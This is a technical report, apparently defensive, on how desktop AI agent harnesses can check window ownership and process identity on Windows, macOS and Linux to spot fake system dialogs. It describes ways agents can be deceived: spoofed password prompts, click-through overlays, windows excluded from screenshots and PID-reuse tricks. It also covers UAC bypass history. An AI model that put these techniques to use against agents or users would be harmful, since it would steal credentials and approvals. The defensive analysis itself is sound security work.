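# Window ownership and process identity as trust signals for desktop agents on Windows, macOS and Linux

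## What a window's owner is, and what a desktop agent needs to know about it

A desktop agent is an AI model that operates a computer through its graphical interface by viewing screenshots, moving the mouse and typing. People use these agents to fill in forms, manage files and work in programs that software can't control any other way. During a task, an agent may encounter a system dialog, a window in which the operating system asks for a password, a permission or administrator approval. A malicious program or a web page can display something that looks identical. If an agent types a password into this spoofed dialog, whoever made it gets the password.

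The operating system usually records which running program created each window, and that record could expose the imitation. The software around the agent may be able to read it before the agent clicks. Windows, macOS and the two display systems used on Linux, X11 and Wayland, differ in who can read the record and how an attacker can make it misleading.

### How a desktop screen comes together

A running program is a process, and the operating system gives each process a number called the process ID (PID). When a process asks the window system for a window, the window system records that process as the window's owner. In this report, "owner" means only the process that asked for the window and implies nothing about the text inside it.

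Older systems had every window paint into the same area of memory. Microsoft's *The Desktop Window Manager* describes how, as a result, a window left a trail when a user dragged it across another that repainted too slowly. Since Windows Vista, each window draws into its own off-screen buffer, and a system component, the Desktop Window Manager, combines the buffers into the picture on the display. Such a component is called a compositor, and macOS and current Linux desktops work in much the same way. On macOS the compositor is the window server, the system process that also keeps track of the windows. On Wayland, too, one program does both jobs, and it is called the compositor. On X11 the server and the compositor are usually separate programs.

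A screenshot records the final colour of each pixel, but not which window or process supplied it. The words and icons in the image don't establish this either, because a process chooses the title of its own window, and any program can use the title "Software Update".

### The loop of screenshot, decision and click

Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the documentation for developers who connect the Claude models to a desktop, describes the usual arrangement. The developer's application sends the model a task, and Claude returns a request, typically for a screenshot. The application captures the screenshot and sends it back. Claude then requests a click at a pair of pixel coordinates in that screenshot, and the application performs the click and reports back. This repeats until Claude stops making requests. The model never connects to the desktop directly. The application, called the harness,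 is ordinary software that takes the screenshots, passes them to the model and carries out the clicks and keystrokes it requests.

OpenAI documents the same loop, but recommends that GPT-6 Astra write short scripts for the harness to run instead of issuing single mouse and keyboard actions.

Anthropic's toolset has 17 actions, which cover screenshots, zooming, the mouse, the keyboard and waiting. None of them returns the owner of a window. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, describes a design in which the agent receives pixels and returns coordinates, and notes that this also lets it work with any application. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) lists the missing information as a weakness called "No Input Provenance". It adds that the agent inherits the user's full session privileges without logging in again, so the agent's clicks have the same privileges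 as the user's.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes designs in which agents read pixels along with the structure of a web page or accessibility metadata (the descriptions of buttons and text that programs supply for screen readers). This extra information helps an agent find the right button, but it is weak evidence of origin because most of it comes from the program under suspicion.

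OpenAI tells developers to treat everything on the screen as untrusted, and says text in a page or document cannot grant permission. This is a sound rule about instructions, but it doesn't help with a genuine system dialog, which is screen content that the agent sometimes has good reason to act on.

*Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that would make use of better information. It splits each view of the interface into a trusted and an untrusted part and hides the untrusted part from the models that choose the action and locate its target. Over 400 tasks on test websites, the agent succeeded 53.55% of the time, against 55.12% for the same kind of agent without the protection. Those runs contained no attacks, so they measure only how the defence affects task success. The case for its security is a formal argument, which assumes that the harness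 already has the split. In the evaluation, the split came from the structure of web pages whose developers the experimenters trusted. A desktop full of windows from different programs has no ready-made split, and window ownership is the closest substitute.

The harness is the natural place to look up a window's owner, because it usually runs ordinary code on the machine and can call the operating system. *HIDAgent* (2026) presents an exception, a toolkit that plugs into a computer as a regular mouse and keyboard and has access only to the screen's pixels. Because it runs no software on the target machine, it cannot query the operating system for a window's owner.

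### The four-link check

Suppose the model wants to press "Allow" in a dialog. Before the harness can treat that dialog as genuine, it has to complete a chain of four links:

1. Find the topmost window at the click point.
2. Get that window's owner from the system.
3. Turn the owner's PID into a verified program.
4. Decide whether that program should be showing this dialog.

Any one of these can fail while the rest work perfectly.

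A harness can identify the wrong window in several ways. Harnesses often shrink screenshots before sending them, and Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* warns that the company's API shrinks oversized images further, so the coordinates Claude returns may not match what the harness expects. A harness that doesn't convert them will look up the wrong spot, and perhaps the wrong window. Typing is a bigger problem because keystrokes go to whatever has keyboard focus, which may not be under the last click. The window to check before entering a password is therefore the focused one. Claude can also return a click, some text to type and another screenshot request as one batch, so checking once per screenshot is not enough. Finally, the window can change between the screenshot and the click, a problem that researchers have tested on working agents.

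Identifying a window's owner depends on what the platform discloses and to whom, and on whether the harness requests the right information. X11, for example, lets a program write a PID onto its own window, so a harness that reads that PID is relying on another identifier the program declared for itself.

The agent then has to use the PID to establish the process's identity, meaning which program it really is, from its file, package or code signature (a cryptographic mark that ties the file to its developer). This step can fail because of PID reuse, a well-documented problem.

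The last link is a judgement about whether the program should be showing the dialog, and no operating system function supplies it. A verified browser may properly ask for a website password, but it should not ask for the computer's administrator password. The harness needs a policy on which dialogs each program may show, and somebody has to write it and keep it current through every system update.

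### PID reuse

Groß's 2018 conference talk *Don't Trust the PID!* explains the flaw on macOS. The system assigns PIDs below 100,000 in increasing order, then wraps around and reuses the PIDs of processes that have exited. A security check that gets a PID and uses it later may therefore examine a different program from the one that prompted the check.

An attacker can cause PID reuse deliberately. A process connects to a privileged service, which records its PID. The process passes the open connection to a second process and exits. The second process starts and ends other processes until the PID counter wraps around to just before the old PID, then triggers the launch of a privileged program, which receives that PID. The second process then sends its request over the connection. The service looks up the PID, finds an authorized program, and carries out the request.

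Groß and a partner used a version of this at the 2017 Pwn2Own hacking contest, against the macOS service that issues authorisations, as part of an escape from Safari's sandbox. He later reported the same weakness in a common macOS function for checking sandbox rules, and Apple assigned a vulnerability number to essentially every affected service it found, nine by his count. The mistake is easy to make. The security firm Quarkslab found it in the software updater of Intego, which sells security software for the Mac.

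On macOS, attackers have a quicker way to defeat a PID check than waiting for PIDs to wrap around. IBM's *Exploiting GOG Galaxy XPC service for privilege escalation in macOS* notes that a process can replace the program it is running with another and keep its PID. A signature check can then pass on a valid program that was not running in that process when the request was sent. Objective-See, a Mac security site, reports that attackers can reliably win this race by filling the service's message queue, which delays the check. It lists SecTaskCreateWithPID, which takes a PID, among the unsafe functions.

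All of these attacks were on services that answer messages, and a window lookup is probably harder to fool. A message can stay in a queue after its sender exits, but a window normally disappears with its owner, so an attacker who gives up a PID usually loses the dialog too. The risk returns if a harness caches its checks. If it verified PID 4120 as a trusted installer an hour ago and stored the result, it will also trust any program that has since received that PID. Groß makes the same point about services that cache PIDs.

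The remedy is an identifier that is less easily reused. On macOS this is the audit token, a structure that the kernel attaches to messages and that includes what Groß calls essentially a 32-bit PID. In *Supported public API to prebind a macOS process occurrence*, a 2026 thread on Apple's developer forum, an Apple support engineer calls the audit token "the canonical identifier for this sort of comparison". He also explains how to establish a process's identity in advance, by starting it suspended, so that its PID cannot be reused, and taking the token then. This works for a program that launches the process itself, but a harness that faces an unexpected dialog did not launch the process behind it, and the engineer says there are far fewer options in that case.

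Linux has a similar mechanism, the PID file descriptor. *For review*, a draft manual page (Kerrisk, 2019), describes how a signal sent by PID can reach the wrong process and offers the descriptor as a stable reference instead. A careful harness can open a descriptor, read the window's owner again, and continue only if the PID is unchanged and the process is still alive.

### Creator, painter and cause

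Even an unbroken chain shows only who created a dialog's window. It doesn't show who drew the window's pixels or who caused it to appear, though the three are easy to confuse.

When a web page displays an imitation dialog, the browser creates the window and the page supplies the pixels. In one attack, Xu laid an invisible layer over a shop's checkout page, inside the browser's own window, so that a click on the order button sent the form to the attacker. The browser owned the window both before and after the attack, so checking the owner would not have revealed the attack.

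In an attacker-triggered genuine dialog, the cause differs from the other two. A malicious program starts an operation that needs approval, and the operating system creates and draws its real prompt, sometimes with wording supplied by that program. Every link of the check succeeds, and a password typed there goes to the operating system as it should, but the attacker still gets the approval.

Window ownership is better for detecting fake system dialogs than for verifying genuine ones. A dialog that looks like it comes from the operating system but belongs to a browser is fake. Even when the right system program owns the dialog, the harness still has to find out why it appeared.

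### Four attackers

The usefulness of an ownership check depends on what the attacker can already do. A web page can do the least, because it runs inside the browser and controls only what the browser lets it show. Even a pop-up it opens belongs to the browser, so a correct owner lookup is strong evidence of whether a dialog comes from the system or from a page imitating one.

The operating system confines a sandboxed app to limited files and functions. The app runs its own code and creates its own windows, so looking up a window's owner leads to the app, and its verified identity shows that it is not part of the operating system. Sandboxing does not rule out tricks with identity, though, since the attacking processes in Groß's examples were sandboxed.

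An ordinary program run as the user can do much more. Xu assumes an attacker of this kind, with no administrator rights and no kernel flaw to exploit, that gets in through a malicious application, a browser extension, a compromised software dependency or a one-click malware delivery. Such a program can place windows over others, start trusted programs and cause real prompts to appear. On Windows, User Interface Privilege Isolation (UIPI) keeps it from controlling the windows of more privileged processes. Xu also assumes that the attacker cannot modify the agent's code. This is optimistic on many desktops, where programs run as the same user can often edit each other's files and settings.

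A program with administrator rights can defeat any check made on the same machine. It can replace the harness's files, read its memory, put its own code inside a program that the harness trusts, or add its own certificate to the list that the system accepts. Some systems protect parts of themselves even from administrators, which makes this harder, but the harness is an ordinary program and rarely has that protection. The harness would get a false answer about a window's owner and have no way to detect it. Choudhary and colleagues exclude this attacker by assuming that the operating system and the agent's runtime can be trusted. A harness outside the machine, as with HIDAgent, is itself safer, but the pixels it receives still come from the compromised computer.

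### Trusted path

Computer security has long used the term "trusted path" for what is missing here, a channel between the user and the operating system that other programs can neither imitate nor intercept. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines it as a mechanism by which a user, through an input device, communicates directly with the system's security functions. Only the user or those functions can activate it, and it "cannot be imitated by untrusted software". Windows partly attempts this with the secure desktop, a separate screen on which administrator prompts appear by default. Under the NIST definition, the user is a person with a keyboard that the operating system can tell apart from software. A harness is software that captures the screen and sends clicks through interfaces other programs can also use, so a path that really shuts out those programs will also shut out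 the agent, unless the operating system makes an exception for it.

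## Windows: what documentation and reverse engineering show

Windows has functions for finding the window under a click, the process that created it, and that process's file and signature. Ordinary programs can call all of them, but the results can mislead because the reported process may be a system component the user has never heard of. Even a correct result doesn't show whether another window is covering the one reported. Microsoft documents some of this behavior. Much of the rest comes from James Forshaw, a researcher at Project Zero, Google's team for finding security flaws, who examines Windows's compiled code and tests how it behaves.

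### From the click to a signed file

Windows refers to each window by a number called a handle. To get from a click to a program, a harness can make four calls:

1. WindowFromPoint takes the screen coordinates of the click and returns the handle of the window there.
2. GetWindowThreadProcessId takes the handle and returns the PID of the process that created the window.
3. QueryFullProcessImageName returns the path of the file that the process is running.
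4. WinVerifyTrust checks the signature on that file.

WindowFromPoint finds the window that would receive a click, which isn't always the window visible at that point. A program can make its own window let clicks through to whatever is behind it. If a malicious program lays such a window over a genuine dialog and paints different words on it, the model reads the false words, the harness looks up the genuine dialog, and the check passes. To detect the overlay, the harness has to list the windows from front to back and find every one that covers the point. Microsoft's *How can I detect that my window has been suppressed* (2020) explains that Windows flags some windows as visible when they are not on the screen, such as those on another virtual desktop, so the harness also has to remove these from the list.

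GetWindowThreadProcessId is more dependable. According to Microsoft's *GetWindowThreadProcessId function (winuser.h)*, it returns the IDs of the thread and process that created the window, which a program can't simply choose.

A harness can guard against PID reuse on Windows with the precaution described for Linux, which is to open the process and then read the window's owner again. This works because Windows does not give a PID to a new process while a program still holds the old process open. A harness that caches its results can also check the process's start time, which a program can read with a very limited access right. The same right is enough to read the file path, according to Microsoft's *QueryFullProcessImageNameA*.

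The signature check has two common pitfalls. Microsoft signs many Windows components through separate catalogue files, so a harness that looks for a signature only inside the program file will treat genuine parts of Windows as unsigned. The opposite mistake is to trust anything Microsoft signed. PowerShell, the Windows scripting tool, has a Microsoft signature, but a script running in it can open a window that looks like anything. The harness's policy therefore has to name particular programs, not just publishers. It also helps to require that the file be in a folder only administrators can write to, so that a malicious program without administrator rights can't put a file there.

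### When the owner is not the program the user sees

Microsoft's description of GetWindowThreadProcessId covers the ordinary case. In three other cases, a harness can misinterpret the function's technically correct result.

Many Microsoft Store apps run inside a frame. The outer window, with the title bar and close button, belongs to a Windows component called ApplicationFrameHost, while the app's own process supplies the content in a window inside it. A harness that looks up the outer window's owner gets the same Microsoft-signed program for every app of this type, so a policy that trusts that program trusts all of them. To identify the app, the harness needs to find the window inside the frame that belongs to a different process. Many other Store apps are conventional desktop programs that own their windows directly.

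A Windows component called conhost creates and draws traditional console windows, the text windows for typing commands. For compatibility, Windows reports the command-line program running in the console as the window's owner, which is usually more useful than reporting conhost. In the newer Windows Terminal, the owner is the terminal itself, and the window lookup does not reveal the separate process running the command in a tab. An installer asking for a password in a Terminal tab will therefore have the same window owner as a malicious script doing the same.

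A window can also contain a child window from another process. In File Explorer's preview pane, for example, a separate process can draw the document preview. A program running as the user can also try to attach its own window inside another program's window. Looking up only the outer window's process then attributes the child window's content to the host program, while a lookup of only the child window doesn't identify the host. It is safer to look up both and continue only if the policy accepts both.

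### Integrity levels

Windows ranks every process by integrity level. Microsoft's *Windows Integrity Mechanism Design*, which dates from Windows Vista, gives the main levels as Low, Medium, High and System. Their numeric values are 4,096 apart, which leaves room for levels in between. A standard user's programs run at Medium. When an administrator signs in, Windows creates two access tokens, which are records of what a process may do, and starts the desktop with the weaker one. The administrator's programs therefore also run at Medium unless the user approves a User Account Control (UAC) prompt to give them administrator rights. A program with those rights is "elevated" and runs at High.

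When a process tries to open a file or another process, Windows compares integrity levels before it consults the ordinary list of permissions. By default, a process can't modify anything at a higher level, even if the permissions allow it. The default is stricter when the target is a process, because a lower-level process can't read its memory either.

This still leaves a Medium harness with some access to an elevated program. In *Reading Your Way Around UAC (Part 1)* (2017), on his blog Tyranid's Lair, Forshaw started the Windows management console with administrator rights and then opened it from an ordinary process. Windows granted three rights: to end the console process, to wait for it to finish, and to query limited information about it. A harness needs the last right to get the file path and start time.

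Forshaw traced this to two design choices. Windows counts the three rights as "execute" access, which the integrity rule for processes doesn't block. And an elevated process's permissions include an entry for the user's sign-in session, which the user's ordinary programs share.

His explanation suggests that the harness will have more trouble with processes that lack this entry. The program that draws genuine administrator prompts runs as SYSTEM, the account Windows uses for itself, and Windows may well refuse to let a Medium harness open it. The harness would then have a PID but no path. It has to treat "access denied" as unknown, not as a sign that the process is genuine, because a malicious program can edit its own permissions so that other programs can't open it.

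A malicious program at Medium integrity can't press a button in an elevated installer, but it has the right to end the installer's process, so it can close the installer and put up a copy in the same place. The harness would detect the switch if it looked up the window's owner again before each action.

Integrity levels are of limited use as evidence of origin. A window that claims to be an administrator prompt but belongs to a Medium process is fake. However, many genuine Windows dialogs are also at Medium, because Explorer, which draws the desktop and taskbar, runs there. A window at High may still be malicious, because the user may have approved a malicious installer or a program may have raised itself without asking. Forshaw showed that any ordinary program could open the access token of an elevated one and use it to gain administrator rights. His *Farewell to the Token Stealing UAC Bypass*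 (2018) reports that Microsoft closed that route in the autumn 2018 release of Windows 10. But Project Zero's *Windows Administrator Protection* states that Microsoft had long since stopped prioritizing such silent bypasses.

### Shatter attacks and UIPI

Windows programs operate largely through messages, such as those for clicking a button, changing some text or closing a window, and they can send messages to each other's windows. Before Vista, any process on the desktop could control any window there. If a service running as SYSTEM showed a window, an ordinary user's program could send it messages and sometimes get it to run code with the service's rights, which was called a shatter attack. Forshaw writes for Project Zero that the usual fix was to remove the windows from the privileged program.

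UAC made that repair impractical, because it put elevated and ordinary programs side by side on one desktop. Microsoft therefore introduced User Interface Privilege Isolation (UIPI) with Vista. It works as follows:

1. When a process first uses the graphics system, Windows reads the integrity level from its access token. This level applies to all of the process's windows and doesn't change afterwards.
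2. When the process sends a message to another program's window, Windows compares the two levels.
3. If the sender's level is equal or higher, Windows delivers the message.
4. If the sender's level is lower, Windows delivers only certain messages, mainly those that read information and those that the receiving program has chosen to allow. It drops the rest but tells the sender that they succeeded.

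UIPI also stops a lower-integrity process from attaching hooks to a higher-integrity one. A hook is a function that Windows calls when something happens in another program, and it can run an attacker's code inside that program.

A lower-integrity process can still read the text of a higher-integrity window and shares a clipboard with it, which is a reason for a harness not to paste passwords. It can also draw over the higher-integrity window. Microsoft states this in its design document, explaining that the graphics model does not control which process paints where. Separate window buffers haven't changed this in practice, because a borderless window placed on top has the same effect.

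UIPI therefore protects a genuine dialog from other programs that try to operate it, but doesn't stop them from imitating it. Suppose an elevated backup tool shows the prompt "Delete all old backups?" If a malicious program at Medium integrity sends a message to press "Yes", Windows drops it. The same program can still open a window with the same appearance and title as the backup tool's and ask for a password. UIPI doesn't block this because the program sends no message to the backup tool.

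The rule also stops a harness at Medium integrity from clicking in an elevated window, and the harness may get no error when it tries. The model would then see an unchanged screenshot and might click again or look for another route. The restriction frustrates the user, but it limits the damage when someone deceives the agent, because the agent can't approve anything in an elevated program.

### UI Access

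The same restriction would have made elevated programs unusable for people who rely on screen readers. Microsoft's solution was UI Access, a flag on a process's access token that lets it past many of UIPI's restrictions. Windows sets the flag only for a program that meets three conditions:

- Its manifest, a block of settings inside the program file, has to request UI Access.
- It needs a signature from a certificate that the computer's own list of trusted authorities accepts.
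- It has to be in a folder that only administrators can write to, such as Program Files.

An administrator can switch off the folder condition. As Forshaw points out, the signature does not have to involve Microsoft, so any developer with an ordinary code-signing certificate can meet the signature condition. Windows shows no prompt when such a program starts, because someone who relies on a screen reader couldn't answer a prompt that appeared before it was running.

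UI Access also raises the program's integrity level. For a standard user, the new level is Medium plus 16, according to both Microsoft's design document and Forshaw's analysis. Forshaw adds that for an administrator, even one whose programs are running at Medium, the level is High.

A harness with UI Access could click and type in elevated windows, bring any window to the front, and read keyboard input meant for programs at every level, so it could keep working after the user approves an installer. A malicious program at Medium could also no longer open the harness to change its memory, which it can usually do when both run at the same level. This would partly justify the assumption in Xu's work that the attacker can't modify the agent's code. The protection is partial because the harness would still load settings from the user's files and registry (the Windows settings database), which the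 attacker can edit.

With UI Access, a deceived agent could approve things in elevated programs. On an administrator's account, the harness would run at High integrity, and a High process can use hooks to inject code into any other High process that has a window. Anyone who took over the harness would therefore gain administrator rights. Forshaw traced five of the nine bypasses he found in Administrator Protection, Microsoft's stricter replacement for UAC, to UI Access. A harness that only needs to identify windows does not need UI Access.

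### The secure desktop

Windows can maintain several desktops, each with its own windows, and display one at a time. When a program requests administrator rights, Windows by default switches from the user's desktop to the secure desktop, shows the prompt over a dimmed background, and switches back when the user answers. Only trusted processes running as SYSTEM can run on the secure desktop, according to Microsoft's *User Account Control*, which recommends showing elevation prompts there to protect against fake prompts and fake mouse cursors.

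A harness normally runs as the user, on the user's desktop, so it should be unable to capture or click a default administrator prompt. A screenshot attempt might return an error, a black image or an old picture of the user's desktop, depending on the capture method. This is an inference, because Microsoft does not discuss screen capture when it describes the setting, but it fits the description of a dialog in protected memory that only trusted system processes can reach. An administrator prompt in the harness's own screenshot is therefore suspect.

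This reasoning does not hold under every UAC setting. Microsoft's *UAC Architecture* describes a slider with four positions, one of which keeps the prompts but does not dim the desktop. In that position, and whenever an administrator turns off the secure desktop policy, genuine prompts appear on the user's desktop, where a harness can capture them in a screenshot. A separate policy, disabled by default, lets programs with UI Access move a standard user's prompts to that user's desktop. Microsoft designed it for remote support, so that a remote administrator can see the prompt and enter a password.

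When the User Account Control slider is at its lowest position, "Never notify", Windows automatically approves administrators' requests for elevation and refuses those of standard users. It shows no prompt in either case, so any administrator prompt is fake. A harness can read these settings from the registry, and changing them takes administrator rights.

The reasoning also depends on how the harness captures the screen. A harness that captures a virtual machine's display from outside the machine will also capture the secure desktop. So will HIDAgent, which reads the screen from another device, and a harness with a helper that runs as SYSTEM.

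User Account Control's secure desktop covers only administrator prompts. Ordinary programs can open another Windows password dialog with their own wording, for example to sign in to a network folder. That dialog appears on the user's desktop, so seeing it in a screenshot is not evidence for or against the request being legitimate.

The secure desktop is a weaker signal for a person than for a harness. Microsoft's *How User Account Control works* says that malware can imitate it by filling the screen with a dimmed picture and a copy of the prompt. A person can see either prompt and has to tell them apart by eye. A harness on the user's desktop can see only the copy, so it can treat any UAC prompt it sees as fake, as long as Windows is still set to show these prompts on the secure desktop, which is the default.

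If a fake prompt imitates one that requires only "Yes" or "No", clicking "Yes" gives the attacker no administrator rights, because the click never reaches Windows. If it imitates a password prompt, the attacker gets any password entered. Microsoft adds that a stolen password doesn't by itself raise the malware's rights, and that Windows has other protections against malware taking control of the interface. But the attacker still has an administrator's password, which may work elsewhere. Under default settings, an agent has no good reason to type an administrator's password into an administrator prompt that appears in its own screenshot.

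These defaults are inconvenient for developers because an agent that needs to install software will stop at a prompt it can neither see nor answer and wait for a person. Turning off the secure desktop avoids the delay but also removes the harness's best evidence that a prompt is fake.

### Windows that are missing from screenshots

An ordinary program can also keep its own windows out of screenshots. Microsoft's *SetWindowDisplayAffinity function (winuser.h)* describes two settings. One leaves the window blank in a capture. The other, which Microsoft added in Windows 10 version 2004, removes the window from the capture, so whatever is behind it appears. A program can apply these settings only to its own top-level windows, so malware can't use them to hide another program's genuine dialog from the agent.

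A malicious program could place a window with a text box over a browser's password field and exclude that window from screenshots. The screenshot would show only the browser, so the model would output a click and some typing, and the password would go into the attacker's window. A person at the screen would see the extra window, but nobody may be watching. The owner lookup handles this case well, because WindowFromPoint finds the window that will receive the click whether or not it appears in screenshots, and that window's PID leads to the attacker's program.

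A harness can also look for hidden windows directly. Microsoft's *GetWindowDisplayAffinity function (winuser.h)* describes a function that reads the setting for any program's window. It works only for some types of window, so a failed call leaves the setting unknown. Legitimate programs also hide windows, so finding one does not prove an attack. Microsoft suggests the setting for the controls of screen recorders, and IOActive (2026), a security firm, traced the screen protection in the messaging program Signal Desktop to the same setting. The reasonable response is for the harness to refuse to click or type where a hidden window covers the target.

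The setting does not reliably keep secrets from an agent, either. Microsoft says the setting does not guarantee protection, since someone could, for example, photograph the screen. IOActive's *The DRM Flag That Isn't DRM* reports that attackers bypass it without much thought.

### GetProcessHandleFromHwnd

The name of the Windows function GetProcessHandleFromHwnd suggests that it was made for the ownership check. It takes a window handle and returns a handle to the process that owns the window, with the right to read and write that process's memory. Forshaw came across it in a published attack on UAC that used Quick Assist, the Windows remote-help program. In a 2026 post for Project Zero, he compared the function's documentation with its code and found three statements in the documentation that were not completely true.

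As of June 2026, Microsoft's *GetProcessHandleFromHwnd* page still states that a program with UI Access can use a hook to put code into an elevated process. Forshaw found that the program also needs an integrity level at least as high as the target's. The same page states that the function works through such a hook, but in Windows 11 the function is part of the kernel and opens the process directly. The page also states that the function succeeds only when both processes run as the same user, but the Quick Assist attack worked under Administrator Protection, where they run as different users.

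Forshaw then compared versions of the function back to Vista:

| Windows version | How the function opens the process | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Vista | Tries to open it normally, then falls back on a hook | Protected processes stay out of reach |
| Windows 10, version 1803 | The kernel opens it without checking permissions, if the caller's integrity level is high enough or it has UI Access | A caller can open even protected processes that have a window |
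| After the fix for CVE-2023-41772 | As before, but a caller relying on UI Access alone now faces the normal permission check | Callers at an equal or higher level can still open protected processes |
| Windows 11, version 24H2 | Requires UI Access and compares protection levels | Blocks the attack on protected processes |

Windows shields protected processes even from administrators. The flaw arose when Microsoft moved the function into the kernel and left out the check for them. Sascha Mayer, who also found the Quick Assist attack, reported the UI Access part of the problem. Microsoft fixed that part as CVE-2023-41772 but did not fix the rest until 24H2. Forshaw expects the remaining flaw to stay in Windows 10 permanently. He cautions that Microsoft may turn on some of the 24H2 changes for only some users, so two computers with the same version could behave differently.

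Version 24H2 also has a switch that forces UIPI on permanently. Before that version, an administrator could turn UIPI off with a registry setting and a restart. Forshaw reads the new switch as a sign that Microsoft intends to remove that option.

For a harness, GetWindowThreadProcessId followed by a limited query is a better choice than GetProcessHandleFromHwnd on every version of Windows, because it needs neither UI Access nor the right to change another program's memory. On current Windows 11, GetProcessHandleFromHwnd fails with an "access denied" error if the harness lacks UI Access.

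## macOS: what the window list and code signatures can prove

Any program in a Mac's graphical session can ask the window server for a list of windows, and each entry contains the owner's PID. An entry may also contain an application name and a title, but programs choose these themselves, so they are weak evidence. To learn which program a PID belongs to, a harness has to check the process's code signature, and macOS has good functions for this. Windows are harder to judge because Apple doesn't document which fields it hides from programs that lack permission, and some genuine system dialogs show wording, or even a password box, supplied by the program that requested them.

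### What the window list contains

CGWindowListCopyWindowInfo returns a set of named fields for each window in the user's session, according to Apple's *CGWindowListCopyWindowInfo(_:_:)*. The harness can ask for all windows or only those above or below a particular one. A harness that runs as a background service outside the graphical session gets nothing.

Apple's *Required Window List Keys* names eight fields that Apple guarantees for every entry. The owner's PID is one of them. The owner's name and the window's title are not, so a harness has to expect either to be missing. These are the most useful fields:

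| Field | Who sets it | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Window number | Window server | Yes |
| Owner PID | Window server | Yes |
| Owner name | Comes from the owning program's own name | No |
| Title | Owning program | No |
| Layer | Owning program | Yes |
| Bounds (position and size) | Owning program, or the user by dragging | Yes |
| Sharing state | Owning program | Yes |

In the window list, only the PID can reliably identify the program that owns a window. The window server gets the PID from the program's connection, so the program can't choose it. The owner name, which Apple's *kCGWindowOwnerName* defines as the name of the application that owns the window, isn't unique because macOS lets two applications have the same name. A malicious application called SecurityAgent would have the same owner name as the Apple program that asks for administrator passwords.

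Ordinary windows are on layer 0, while menus and the Dock are on other layers. A program can raise its own windows, so a dialog that appears above everything else may still be fake. The sharing state records whether a program has excluded its window from screen captures. If an excluded window covers the target of a click, the harness has the same reason to stop as it does on Windows.

macOS lists on-screen windows from front to back, according to a comment in WebRTC (2014), the open-source code that browsers use for video calls and screen sharing. A harness can therefore take the first window in the list whose bounds contain the click point. It has to convert the point from screenshot pixels to layout units first, because the bounds are in layout units, and on a high-resolution display one unit is usually two pixels wide.

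WebRTC can also skip every window outside layer 0, which suits a menu of windows to share. A harness that copied this filter would miss many system dialogs and any overlay that a malicious program had raised above them.

The bounds are only a rectangle, so they don't show whether the window is transparent at the click point or lets clicks through to the window behind. The windowNumber(at:belowWindowWithWindowNumber:) method in AppKit, Apple's interface framework, follows the same rules as a real click. A harness can use it to find the window that will receive the click, then look through the list for an overlay in front of that window, as on Windows.

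### ScreenCaptureKit and accessibility

With Apple's newer capture framework, ScreenCaptureKit, the harness doesn't have to look up a window's application separately. Apple's *SCWindow* lists a number, title, layer and owning application for each window. Apple's *SCRunningApplication* gives that application's PID, display name and bundle identifier, a string such as com.apple.Safari.

In a 2022 presentation transcribed by Nonstrict, Apple described these properties as read-only, meaning the harness can't change them. The other program's developer still chose the display name and bundle identifier, so ScreenCaptureKit provides the same kind of evidence as the older list, and the PID is again the only useful starting point.

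A harness can use macOS accessibility functions to find the button, text field or other element at a given point. The lookup follows the stacking order of the windows, according to TeamDev's *AXUIElement*, which documents a Java version of Apple's functions. The harness can then request the PID of the application that owns the element. The code of *native-devtools-mcp 0.10.1*, a tool that lets agents operate desktop programs, includes both calls.

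The accessibility functions are most useful before an agent types, because they can find the focused element whichever application is active. A harness can get that element's PID and check it just as it would check a window's owner.

Element descriptions are much less reliable. *hs.axuielement*, part of the manual for the Mac automation tool Hammerspoon, explains that its functions can reach only what an application's developers make available. A malicious program can label its text field however it likes.

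Even the PID may need interpretation. WebKit, the engine behind Safari, runs web pages in processes separate from the browser. In a code review (WebKit, 2023), developers discussed storing the PID of the "presenting application" for use by the accessibility code. This suggests that an element in a web page can have the browser's PID even though another process produced it. The browser's PID is usually more useful to a harness, but it doesn't identify the process that drew the pixels.

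### The two permissions

A harness needs the Screen & System Audio Recording permission to take screenshots of other programs, and the Accessibility permission to click, type and read accessibility elements. The user grants both in System Settings. Reading a window owner's PID from the window list requires neither, so the ownership check needs no additional permission.

macOS has no counterpart to the integrity levels that limit which windows a Windows program can operate. A program with Accessibility permission can operate the windows of nearly every other application, apart from certain system dialogs. If the user starts a command-line harness from Terminal, macOS usually applies the permissions to Terminal itself, and any other script the user runs there gets the same access.

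macOS also shows reminders about apps that have screen recording permission. They appeared weekly during testing of macOS 15 and monthly at its release, and Apple made them less frequent for regularly used apps in 15.1, according to MacRumors' *Apple Tweaks Screen Recording App Permissions to Decrease Popup Frequency* (2024). The reminder reads that the app "is requesting to bypass the system private window picker". An agent may therefore encounter a genuine system dialog about its own harness during a task.

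Users can't always review this access in System Settings. A developer reported in *Issue: Plain Executables Do Not Appear Under "Screen & System Audio Recording"* that in macOS 26.1, command-line programs outside an app bundle could get the permission and capture the screen without appearing in the list.

### Which fields macOS hides

When Apple introduced the screen recording permission in macOS 10.15 in 2019, it provided no reliable function for checking whether a program had it. Developers inferred whether it had been granted from the window list, and their workarounds are the best record of what macOS hides.

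Mozilla developers considered checking for screen recording permission by testing whether window names were visible, since the names appeared only with that permission. Chromium (2020), the open-source project behind Chrome, used this check for macOS 10.15. Its code looks for a normal or Dock window belonging to another process and treats a visible name on any such window as proof of permission.

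The method was fragile. Firefox initially checked only the windows on screen. In full-screen mode, that list lacked the windows the check needed, so Mozilla found Firefox behaving as if it had no screen recording permission. *Detecting Screen Recording Permission on Catalina* (2019), a post on Michael Tsai's blog, quotes a developer who found no correlation between access to a window's name, owner and pixels.

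According to more recent comments in Common Agent Runtime's *car-desktop 0.26.0*, code for agents that operate a desktop, macOS still returns the PID, layer and bounds when the caller lacks permission, but leaves the title empty. The comments date this to macOS 12.3 and later, whereas the Chromium code implies that titles were already missing in 10.15.

In July 2026 a developer reported on Apple's forum that access to window owners' names had changed between macOS versions (*CGWindowListCopyWindowInfo returns kCGWindowOwnerName for other apps without Screen Recording permission*). On macOS 26, a program without Screen Recording permission got entries for other programs' windows, but the owner names were blank. On the fourth beta of macOS 27 the names were included, although the system's own check confirmed that the program had no permission. The developer asked whether this was deliberate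 or a bug.

The Apple engineer who replied did not say that either version was correct. He said Apple's reference page for the function doesn't mention any link between the permission and the fields, so which fields appear "is undocumented and may change at any time". He recommended CGPreflightScreenCaptureAccess for checking the permission and ScreenCaptureKit for listing windows. Chromium had already adopted CGPreflightScreenCaptureAccess for macOS 11. He saw no need for a bug report.

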